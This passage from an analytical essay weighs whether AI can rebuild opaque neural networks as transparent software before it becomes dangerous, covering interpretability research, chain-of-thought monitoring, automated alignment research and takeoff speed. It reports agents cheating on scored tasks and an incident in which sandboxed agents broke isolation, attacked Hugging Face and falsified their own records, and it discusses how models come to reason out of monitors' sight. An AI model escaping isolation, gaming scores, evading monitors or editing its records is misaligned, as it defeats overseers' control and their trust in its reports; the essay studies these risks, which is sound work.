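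People who don't expect superintelligence soon have much less reason to accept a slowdown. The writer Ramez Naam calls the controls on computing authoritarian in effect, though not in intent. Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is unsure how fast AI will advance, and suggests agreeing in advance on events that would make both sides take a slowdown more seriously, such as unemployment above 25 per cent or severe pandemics. Sceptics could accept this because they expect none of these things to happen. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have already crossed many supposed red lines for AI. A severe pandemic caused by AI would also show that the dangerous period had already begun, so an agreement meant to keep AI useful but manageable would need earlier triggers, such as results from capability tests.

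Since Plan A appeared, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have made new commitments, which Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses. According to Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting. Mowshowitz quotes Greenblatt as saying that verification and very strong transparency would achieve a good deal even if governments adopted little else. But Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. If governments waited to order it until AI reached the sweet spot, AI might pass that level before they could check on each other.

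## The case that no safer alternative was available

Even if the danger comes first, lock-in does little harm if every other way of building capable AI would have been about as dangerous as neural networks. In the timing model, where neural networks carry a hazard of 5 per cent a year, lock-in lowers the chance of surviving a four-year exposure by only 3.3 percentage points if the alternative carries 4 per cent. If the alternative carries 7 per cent, lock-in protects people, because the world would have a 75.6 per cent chance of surviving the four years with the alternative and an 81.9 per cent chance with neural networks.

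Whether this view is right depends on what other designs would be like at the same level of ability, and nobody has built them.

### Symbols without labels

Small symbolic models look easy to read. In a standard example, in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that much of this readability comes from the words that label the parts. The calculations don't use those words, so the same model could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how those affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's productivity. If someone replaces the words with random strings, the model works exactly as before, but a reader can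 no longer tell what it is about.

Finding out what each string stands for is then much like finding out what a neuron responds to, and Wentworth thinks people are no better at it. The label "tree" doesn't show that a variable tracks trees. He suggests that people may even be lucky that neural networks are winning, because at least nobody wrongly believes they understand these networks.

This matters little for a model with five parts that a person drew, but it would matter a great deal for one that a machine had learned. A medical system might have 50 million rules such as "if v48213 is true and v90177 is false, then v3306 is true with probability 0.62". The learning program created these variables because they helped to predict which patients would get worse. Anyone can follow a single rule, and the system can list every rule behind a diagnosis. But v3306 might stand for failing kidneys,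 for a ward where the nurses take more blood tests, or for some mixture that has no name. Someone who read one rule a second for eight hours a day would need nearly five years to read them all, and would still not know what they meant.

Before Wentworth, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) questioned the common claim that deep neural networks are uninterpretable while linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, are interpretable. A linear model with 100,000 inputs has a simple form, but nobody can keep all its weights in mind.

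A reviewer of Wentworth's post agreed with its main point but thought the title too strong, because size matters too. A probabilistic program that does a job with five unlabelled numbers is easier to understand than a neural network that needs 5,000, but if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, people can't really understand either. So it matters how much smaller another kind of system could be at equal competence. Nobody can measure this yet, because no symbolic system translates, plans and writes as well as a language model.

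Much of the argument also doesn't apply to proofs. Someone could replace every name in a sorting program with a random string, and a proof that the program sorts correctly would still hold. But the difficulty remains for specifications about the outside world, as Andrew Dickson's objection implies. Wentworth could therefore be right about general-purpose AI, and software proved correct could still be an option for jobs like access control.

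Designers can also fix the meanings in advance by making the learning program use variables that people have defined. The medical system, for example, might have to work with blood pressure, infection and kidney function. It would stay readable but would probably be less accurate, because it couldn't use patterns that nobody had named.

### The measured price of a readable network

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured such a trade-off by comparing two kinds of neural network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, which in effect removes those connections. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was left. Each neuron then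 has so few connections that the network can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do it with everything else fixed at its average value. The circuits in sparse networks were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, dense networks that predicted code equally well.

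They could read some of these circuits in full. In Python, a string must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One neuron in the network responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. When the string is due to end, the network uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections.

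Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and compares the average to a threshold. The average shrinks as a list gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. An explanation that predicts a mistake nobody had noticed is much better evidence of understanding than one that is only plausible.

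Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day. Circuits for more complicated behaviour were harder to read, and some concepts in them were still spread across several nodes. The sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability. At that rate, the sparse equivalent of a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, and each answer would cost more too. The team had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that sparse models will ever reach the frontier.

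*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looked at single weights instead of circuits and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models had understandable roles, far more than in dense models.

So, at least among small networks on simple tasks, some systems are easier to read than others of equal ability. But sparse models are not yet an attainable alternative for general-purpose AI. A company that switched to them today would have at least a hundred times its competitors' costs and would still lack a readable version of its best model.

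There may be a way to use the method with less compute. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with bridges that translate internal signals between the two. They gave the models a double-quoted string, changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, and translated that change into the dense model's signals. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. If this works on large models, developers could make a model transparent in one narrow area, such as deception, and keep the dense network for everything else.

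### Reasoning in words

Dense language models offer some visibility that another design might lack. A language model generates text in small pieces, passing signals through a fixed number of layers for each one. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only as text that the model produces and then takes back as input. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that any long enough series of steps has to pass through the text. This written reasoning, the model's chain of thought, is usually in ordinary language because the model was trained on human writing.

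A second AI can read a model's chain of thought and raise an alarm before the model acts. Models that were about to cheat have written things like "Let's hack". Monitoring is more reliable when a model needs to write out its reasoning to do the task than when it merely tends to. Even then, it may write down harmless steps and leave out incriminating ones.

An AI that did all its reasoning in numbers might be more dangerous than an equally capable language model. If the likely alternatives were like that, the world was lucky to lock in to language models.

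But developers can lose the advantage of readable reasoning without leaving the current paradigm. Korbak and colleagues warned that much heavier use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could make its reasoning drift away from readable English. Training a model to make its reasoning look good could make that reasoning a less faithful guide to its decisions. New architectures might let models think at length without words.

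The early measurements were fairly encouraging. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, announced in December 2025, found that most leading models were "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable" and that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced their monitorability. A year later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they anticipated.

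One of the institute's tests used maths problems that models had to solve without writing down any working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, had already reported safety researchers' concerns about how little of Astra's reasoning was visible, and noted that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes.

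Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, investigated the causes at OpenAI. Part of the explanation is that models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, also reason better without writing out their steps. Some architecture changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. Wang and colleagues call these measures imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they scale. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link between perplexity and monitorability, and mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends signals through the same layers several times and so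 can take more steps before it writes anything.

This is a serious problem for the argument, because every developer is trying to predict text better. Ordinary progress within the paradigm reduces what made it comparatively safe, and the loss may be greatest when models are most dangerous. Some protection could last longer. Korbak and colleagues think the gravest harms probably require extended planning, and seizing power would take far more thought than a 40-minute maths problem.

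Developers may also be able to repair some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that directly rewards models for reasoning that lets a monitor predict their behaviour. This training substantially restored monitorability in models where researchers had degraded it, and improved it in models where they had not. But it probably mostly affects a model's tendency to write out its reasoning, so a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning would still be able to do so.

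Because of this erosion, a single hazard rate may describe language models badly. Suppose they carry a hazard of 3 per cent a year for two years, while people can still read their reasoning, and 5 per cent a year for the next two, while an alternative carries 4 per cent throughout. The chance of surviving all four years is 85.2 per cent with either technology, but 86.9 per cent if people start with language models and switch after two years. Lock-in can therefore do harm by preventing the switch, even if no alternative was better at the start, and comparing the two technologies only over the full four years would miss that harm.

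### A worse successor

Switching would be a mistake, though, if the next paradigm were more dangerous. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, expects it to be. His *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) describes a scenario once common in discussions of AI risk. A small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, and it soon kills everyone. Most safety researchers now consider this extremely unlikely or already refuted. Byrnes finds it much more plausible because he expects future AI that learns more like a brain to overtake language models.

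*Foom & Doom 2* (2025) argues that, without a conceptual breakthrough, brain-like AI would scheme against people and not care whether they lived or died. It accepts that Claude's apparent niceness is some evidence about today's language models, which get much of their behaviour by imitating human writing. Brain-like AI would instead learn to pursue whatever scored highly under its reward function, an explicit rule for scoring outcomes. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* treats the design of that rule as a central unsolved problem. For example, a reward for satisfied users might lead a capable enough system to take control of the satisfaction ratings.

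If Byrnes is right, lock-in could help by keeping researchers away from a worse design. But this protection would be weak. If the design needed little computing power, a small team with no stake in the big data centres could develop it. Language models that help with research might also lead people to it sooner.

His argument also concerns a successor that spreads because it is more capable, and whose workings people still can't read. It gives a reason to be careful about which paradigm comes next, but no reason to think that proved software or sparse networks would be more dangerous than what they replaced.

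One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* replied that developers could combine the new paradigm with imitation learning or existing language models, which would make the advance more gradual. That might also preserve some of the human habits that make language models comparatively safe. Byrnes maintains in his revised introduction that language models still have large gaps in long-term planning and in carrying plans out. Their progress in 2026, when agents completed whole software projects and very long machine-checked proofs, makes it less certain that a different paradigm will be needed, but it doesn't make such a paradigm any safer if one arrives.

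### What earlier investment could have bought

Transparent AI may be uncompetitive today only because so few people have worked on it. If so, the commitment to neural networks would be at least what Liebowitz and Margolis call second-degree path dependence, which involves a real loss.

For their sparse-network experiment, Gao and colleagues used an architecture much like that of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and they cite research on removing weights from networks that goes back to 1990. Somebody could have run a similar experiment years earlier, but it is much less clear that it would have led to a competitive system. Gao and colleagues see "considerable room for improvements" in efficiency, but also "fundamental constraints" that will probably stop networks with scattered zeros from ever approaching dense ones. Part of the gap may result from lock-in, because AI chips are very good at multiplying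 full grids of numbers and gain little from zeros in irregular places. Different chips might have narrowed the gap, though nobody knows by how much.

Money might not have been enough to make symbolic AI a viable alternative, since it once led the field and still fell behind. But its early researchers had far less computing power than is available today and no capable AI to help them write rules.

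Better evidence would come from training readable and dense networks of several sizes and tracking over time how much more computing power the readable ones need to reach the same ability. If that gap shrank steadily as more people worked on it, an earlier start would probably have helped. A thousandfold gap that halved every year would close in about ten years, so work that began in 2015 would have closed it by 2025. If the gap stayed above a hundredfold after years of well-funded effort, or grew with the size of the model, this route probably offered no readable alternative. Gao and colleagues also raise the possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", in which case no amount of funding would have produced a full explanation.

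Researchers would need a different test for Wentworth's claim. They could train a large symbolic model and a neural network to do the same job equally well, remove every label, and ask auditors to predict where each will fail. If the auditors did no better with the symbolic model, his argument would hold at that scale.

Developers also had safer options within the paradigm. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could match a larger one reasoning briefly and had reasoning that was easier to monitor, although each answer cost more. Korbak and colleagues suggested going back to an earlier version of a model if training made it harder to monitor, and considering whether to proceed with an architecture that hides its reasoning. Developers knew of these options by 2025, and they are probably far cheaper than a hundredfold increase in computing power. A company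 that rejects them to keep up with its rivals may be making an avoidable error even if neural networks were the best paradigm available.

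## Evidence on which ability comes first

Safer options of this kind would matter less if AI would soon be able to build transparent systems but was still some way from having dangerous abilities. By December 2026, nobody had observed either kind of ability in full, but researchers had measured parts of both.

### Proofs of enormous theorems

The results that seem to best support an early rebuild date come from mathematics. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. This is slow for people because published proofs skip steps that experts consider obvious and build on centuries of earlier results. Mathematicians expected to spend years formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that dozens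 of agents running one of its Claude models had formalised it in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. The researcher in charge gave only occasional instructions about which part to tackle next.

The agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that maps how the statements depend on one another and helps each agent choose what to prove next. By November, 1,000 agents with a newer model had proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer them, and their proof was a seventh as long. However, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) explains that they had a head start, because they began with a list of 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, and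 47 smaller results from the first proof.

The company Axiom Math took on a much longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original, by about 100 mathematicians, fills roughly 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. Most of the mistakes they found in the published work were minor, but 34 departures from it were noteworthy, and in one case they had to reach the result a different way.

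This happened much faster than people close to the work expected. By early September 2026, a team based mainly at Tsinghua University had spent seven months using AI to formalise four theorems on the way to the classification. One of the four had previously taken 15 people six years. 科学网's *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (2026), a Chinese news report, paraphrases team member Zhou Yuan as saying that the full classification was still an enormous distance away. Axiom announced it 53 days later. This is a reason to be less sure that rebuilding is decades away, and less sure about when the danger will come.

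### Why general competence is harder to re-express

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, which Lean's main library already contained, so a program could confirm that the agents had proved the right statement and not a more convenient one. Nobody can write a comparable specification of what a language model does. In translation, which is only one of its abilities, the French phrase "il pleut des cordes" literally means "it is raining ropes", but a good translator would write "it is pouring". A specification that requires the translation to mean the same as the original has to define sameness of meaning in a way that works for jokes and contracts as well as the weather.

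Mathematicians had also written out the proofs in words. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof. A neural network, however, comes with no account of how it works, so the first job is to discover one. AI can also go beyond existing proofs. Anthropic mentions that recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, produced new mathematics, but that conjecture also has an exact statement.

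Lean also rejects a faulty step immediately, and agents can prove thousands of small statements separately. Agents get much less helpful feedback on a program extracted from a network, which might pass every test its builders think of and still fail on a subject they didn't test, such as Finnish tax law. No one knows whether a network's abilities can be cleanly separated, either. If a model uses the same machinery to translate, plan and write code, agents may not be able to extract one ability at a time.

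The projects are still relevant to rebuilding because, besides searching for proofs, the agents turned informal writing into exact definitions and supplied assumptions missing from the original text. Engineers do similar work when they turn an official encryption standard or an industrial controller's manual into a specification. Together with the rising success rates for code with proofs, this suggests that verified software for well-defined jobs could arrive soon.

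Flaws in the checker matter more when proofs are this long, because nobody will catch a false step by reading 13 million lines. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 that let it accept an invalid proof of the same theorem.

### AI as an alignment researcher

Leike's proposal depends instead on how good AI is at alignment research, which two experiments tested in 2026.

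Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, concerns a small version of the problem people would face in supervising an AI cleverer than themselves. A weak model teaches a stronger one, and the researcher tries to get the stronger one to do better than its teacher. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(strong model after training − weak teacher) / (strong model at its best − weak teacher).

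"At its best" means after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 per cent and the strong model scores 75 when it could reach 80, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, each starting from a different vague suggestion and sharing its results on a forum. They recovered 0.97 in a total of 800 hours, for about $18,000.

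The methods, which the agents had developed on chat tasks, did not transfer so well. The best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea this way and used a simple scoring method, so this failure may be weak evidence. But the agents seem to have exploited peculiarities of the models and data they had, and a method for aligning a future AI has to work on a model that doesn't exist yet.

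Some of the agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and ignore the teacher. The researchers knew what an honest solution looked like, so they were able to catch and disqualify these entries.

#### Ten failures instead of one

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 a broader task, which was to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They could train the model for about 30 minutes at a time, and a separate system scored the result.

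In August, the researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the model's original performance and a perfect score. For each behaviour they took the geometric mean over several benchmarks, so a method that did nothing on one benchmark would score zero even if it helped on the others. Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed 26 per cent of the gap for sycophancy, 41 per cent for power-seeking, 82 per cent for deception and 96 per cent for reward hacking. These figures are not directly comparable with April's 0.97, which was measured against the best the strong model could do rather than a perfect score.

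For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of the difference came from luck and repeated attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest.

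Transfer was better than in April. For all ten behaviours, the leading method improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The method may also have made the models somewhat less useful. Their scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by roughly 10 to 12 points in half of them, but the test was too coarse to tell whether their ability had really declined.

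The most relevant result for Leike's plan comes from a smaller experiment in the same paper, in which a weaker model helped to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 produced only about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. However, the two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI, and the audit covered only the ten behaviours that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

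In both experiments, the agents retrained opaque models to behave better but did not make them easier to read. Such retraining could lower the hazard rate during the exposure without bringing the rebuild date closer. Both experiments also gave the agents a number to improve, whereas Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research is most dangerous when only people can judge whether it has worked. Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because the worst failures might appear only in tasks that last for days, and researchers would need many such runs to study them. If so, AI would speed up both kinds of research but widen the gap between them.

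### Reading the networks

Evidence of rapid progress is weakest for extraction, the step of working out what a network has learned. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. The team now gives more weight to safety research that could be useful immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

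Anthropic's team also made the decision because models now do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning catches fewer problems, and because the company needs to investigate cases in which its models have misbehaved. The decision suggests that a team with access to some of the best models doesn't expect a full explanation soon enough to help with its most urgent problems, but given these other reasons, it doesn't imply that the team thinks one is impossible. A full explanation might also arrive later with fewer people working towards it, unless AI takes over the work.

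Lindsey is more hopeful about translating a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this. One copy of a model turns a snapshot of the activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. A second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, which are harder to produce when the description leaves out something important. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

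Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind, though Lindsey considers them too unreliable to be the main defence. These tools may also do more to postpone the danger date than to bring the rebuild forward. Knowing that a model suspects it is being tested helps the people monitoring it, but does not let anyone write a program that could do what the model does.

Some researchers are much more optimistic about full explanation. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Many researchers had concluded from early image networks that neurons mix unrelated concepts, which would make them very hard to read. Cammarata attributes that conclusion to flaws in the design of those networks and in the tools for studying them. In one of those networks, almost no neurons in the last layer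 made sense, but at least 99 per cent did after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this works on their models, whose designs are secret. Even if it does, labelling neurons is only part of extraction. A list of what every employee of a bank does each day would not be enough to run the bank. Still, if Cammarata is right, someone trying to rebuild a network would begin with readable parts, and the rebuild date could be considerably earlier than the change at Anthropic suggests.

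### Judgement in real research

Nobody has told AI which parts of a network to extract first, or how to recognise that an explanation has missed something important. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026) bears on whether AI could work this out. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. No model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

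On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. That preference would be a serious fault in an automated researcher, since it would lead the AI to discard a correct explanation in favour of its own. It does less harm in agents that formalise mathematics, because Lean rejects invalid proofs whichever proof the agent prefers.

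Epoch AI's own work is a narrow sample, and its staff are not trying to rebuild neural networks. Still, models of the same generation can formalise a famous theorem in just over a day but cannot produce a research report that their examiners would accept from an employee. AI may be close to being able to rebuild networks if the work is mostly proof and repeated testing, but it is probably further away if the work depends on deciding what matters.

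### What AI has already been able to do

The most alarming evidence about the danger date comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

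The agents had got past their restrictions, cooperated in large numbers and attacked a real company in pursuit of a goal that their developers had not intended. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) adds details from the official reports. Many agents looked for ways to edit or delete their own records. METR found successful small-scale falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed better ones. The investigators relied mostly on what the agents had written and could not question the main model afterwards. As far as the reports show, nobody examined that model's internal activity.

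This is a practical drawback of opacity, but the incident is weaker evidence than it may seem about when AI becomes dangerous. According to OpenAI, its current monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running at the time. If so, the agents got past poor protection, and better protection might have stopped them. But OpenAI's claim is untested, and it offers little reassurance because the agents were already trying to change the records the monitor would have read.

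#### Serious harm and irreversible catastrophe

A cyberattack that shuts down hospitals for a week could kill people, but it would not be an irreversible catastrophe in the sense that matters here, because the rest of the world could recover, repair the computers and change the rules. People were able to investigate the Hugging Face attack and strengthen their defences, but an AI takeover might leave nobody able to do either. To take over, the agents would have needed to keep control despite efforts to switch them off, and nothing in METR's findings shows that they could have done so.

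Smaller disasters provide some warning, because they show which protections fail and whether models attempt things their developers have forbidden. But the number of incidents could rise just because more people use AI, and a catastrophe could be close even with very few incidents if the systems were waiting for a better opportunity.

Misuse raises a similar difficulty. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at hacking than earlier models, to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic has since released the same class of model to everyone with added safeguards. According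 to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), these are one model under two names, and organisations must apply for access to Mythos, which has fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology.

Better hacking does not amount to an ability to destroy civilisation, and it also helps defenders who repair flaws before anyone exploits them. But the size of the jump still matters for the timing. Suppose people expect AI to be able to rebuild its opaque predecessors six months before it can cause an irreversible catastrophe. If the dangerous ability arrives seven months ahead of trend and the rebuilding ability arrives on schedule, the dangerous ability will come first by a month.

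#### Low risk, for the wrong reason

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, gives the most direct judgement about the danger date. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

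If METR is right, the dangerous period had not begun by July 2026, at least for misalignment in Anthropic's models. Its review did not settle whether criminals could use those models to cause a catastrophe, or what other companies' models could do. The protection from limited capability is also temporary, because developers are working to make models more capable as fast as they can.

### What the comparison supports

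The evidence best supports the view that both dates were still ahead in late 2026, though it is stronger for the rebuild date. Nobody has converted a general-purpose network into readable software of similar ability, and such a conversion would be hard to miss. The catastrophe date is less certain because a system might be able to cause a catastrophe without showing any sign of it, and some of the most capable systems are not public. For example, OpenAI told METR that the main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model not intended for release.

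AI has clearly become useful for some safety work before it could take over the world. It can write proofs on a scale that no human team could match and find ways to reduce several kinds of bad behaviour. This counts against Rogero's doubt that AI could make meaningful progress on alignment before it became catastrophically dangerous. He could reply that improving a score on a known test is the easy part, and that the hard part is dealing with failures that no test covers. The experiments so far do not contradict that reply, but they suggest that Carlsmith's sweet spot is real for at least some tasks.

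This evidence provides much less support for the hope that general rebuilding will come first. Extraction and research judgement still seem to be missing, and greater general capability is the most obvious way to get both. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because capability was limited, so the progress that would make the rebuild possible could also remove the main protection against catastrophe. This favours the view that the danger comes first, unless extraction needs much less capability than it seems to (perhaps because Cammarata is right about neurons) or developers improve their safeguards in the meantime.

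The weaknesses Epoch AI found could delay the danger as well as the rebuild, because an AI that settles for its first attempt would probably be bad at taking over the world. They would do less to delay a catastrophe from misuse, because a human attacker could supply the judgement that the AI lacks.

### Measurements nobody has

To test rebuilding directly, researchers could give an AI a capable network and ask it to write readable software that does the same things. They would then run both on tasks the AI had not seen. They could score the result much as Anthropic did in April, by measuring how much of the network's advantage over a simple program the readable software recovers. If the simple program scores 40 per cent, the network 90 and the readable software 70, the software has recovered 60 per cent of the advantage. Repeating the test on each new generation of models would show whether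 that share rises with capability, as Tegmark conjectures.

To measure the danger, developers could test how often AI agents get past the protections in use, with monitors running and skilled people helping the agents. The results would mean little unless the test could also detect a dangerous system. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is dangerous, and that the test never raises a false alarm. A pass reduces that chance to about 0.6 per cent if the test detects 95 per cent of dangerous systems, but only to about 4.3 per cent if it detects 60 per cent. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods concern this detection rate, which researchers can estimate by deliberately training some models to misbehave and checking how many the test detects.

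The existing results also come from different systems. Opus 4.6 did the alignment research in April and Opus 4.8 did most of it in August, an internal Claude model formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, and an OpenAI research model led the attack on Hugging Face. To compare when the two abilities arrive, researchers would need to test the same models for both over several generations. Even then, they would have to guess what score on the test of dangerous abilities meant that an AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe, since they could not safely let one try.

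## How takeoff speed changes the gap

If AI research and everything else sped up tenfold, the danger date, the rebuild date and the replacement date would all arrive ten times sooner and in the same order. A two-year exposure would last about ten weeks, and AI would improve as much in those weeks as it would otherwise have improved in the two years. Takeoff speed matters because some steps don't accelerate. For example, engineers have to wait for winter to see how a new power-grid controller performs in it, however quickly AI designed the controller.

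### Fast research and slow replacement

In an illustrative case, AI needs 30 months of research at today's pace to become dangerous and 24 months to become able to build transparent alternatives. People then need a fixed 12 months to test the alternatives and replace the opaque systems. At today's pace, they finish in month 36, after six months of exposure to dangerous opaque AI. If research is ten times faster, AI can build the alternatives after 2.4 months and becomes dangerous after 3, but replacement lasts until month 14.4. The exposure grows to 11.4 months, during which AI advances by 114 months' worth of progress at today's pace. In both cases, AI can build the alternatives before it becomes dangerous.

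If research runs at k times today's pace, the exposure in months is

12 − 6/k,

or zero if that is negative. The 6 is the head start that rebuilding has over danger, measured in months of research at today's pace.

| Pace of research | Rebuild date (month) | Danger date (month) | Replacement date (month) | Exposure (months) | AI progress during the exposure (months at today's pace) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
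| Half | 48 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Today's | 24 | 30 | 36 | 6 | 6 |
| Double | 12 | 15 | 24 | 9 | 18 |
| Tenfold | 2.4 | 3 | 14.4 | 11.4 | 114 |

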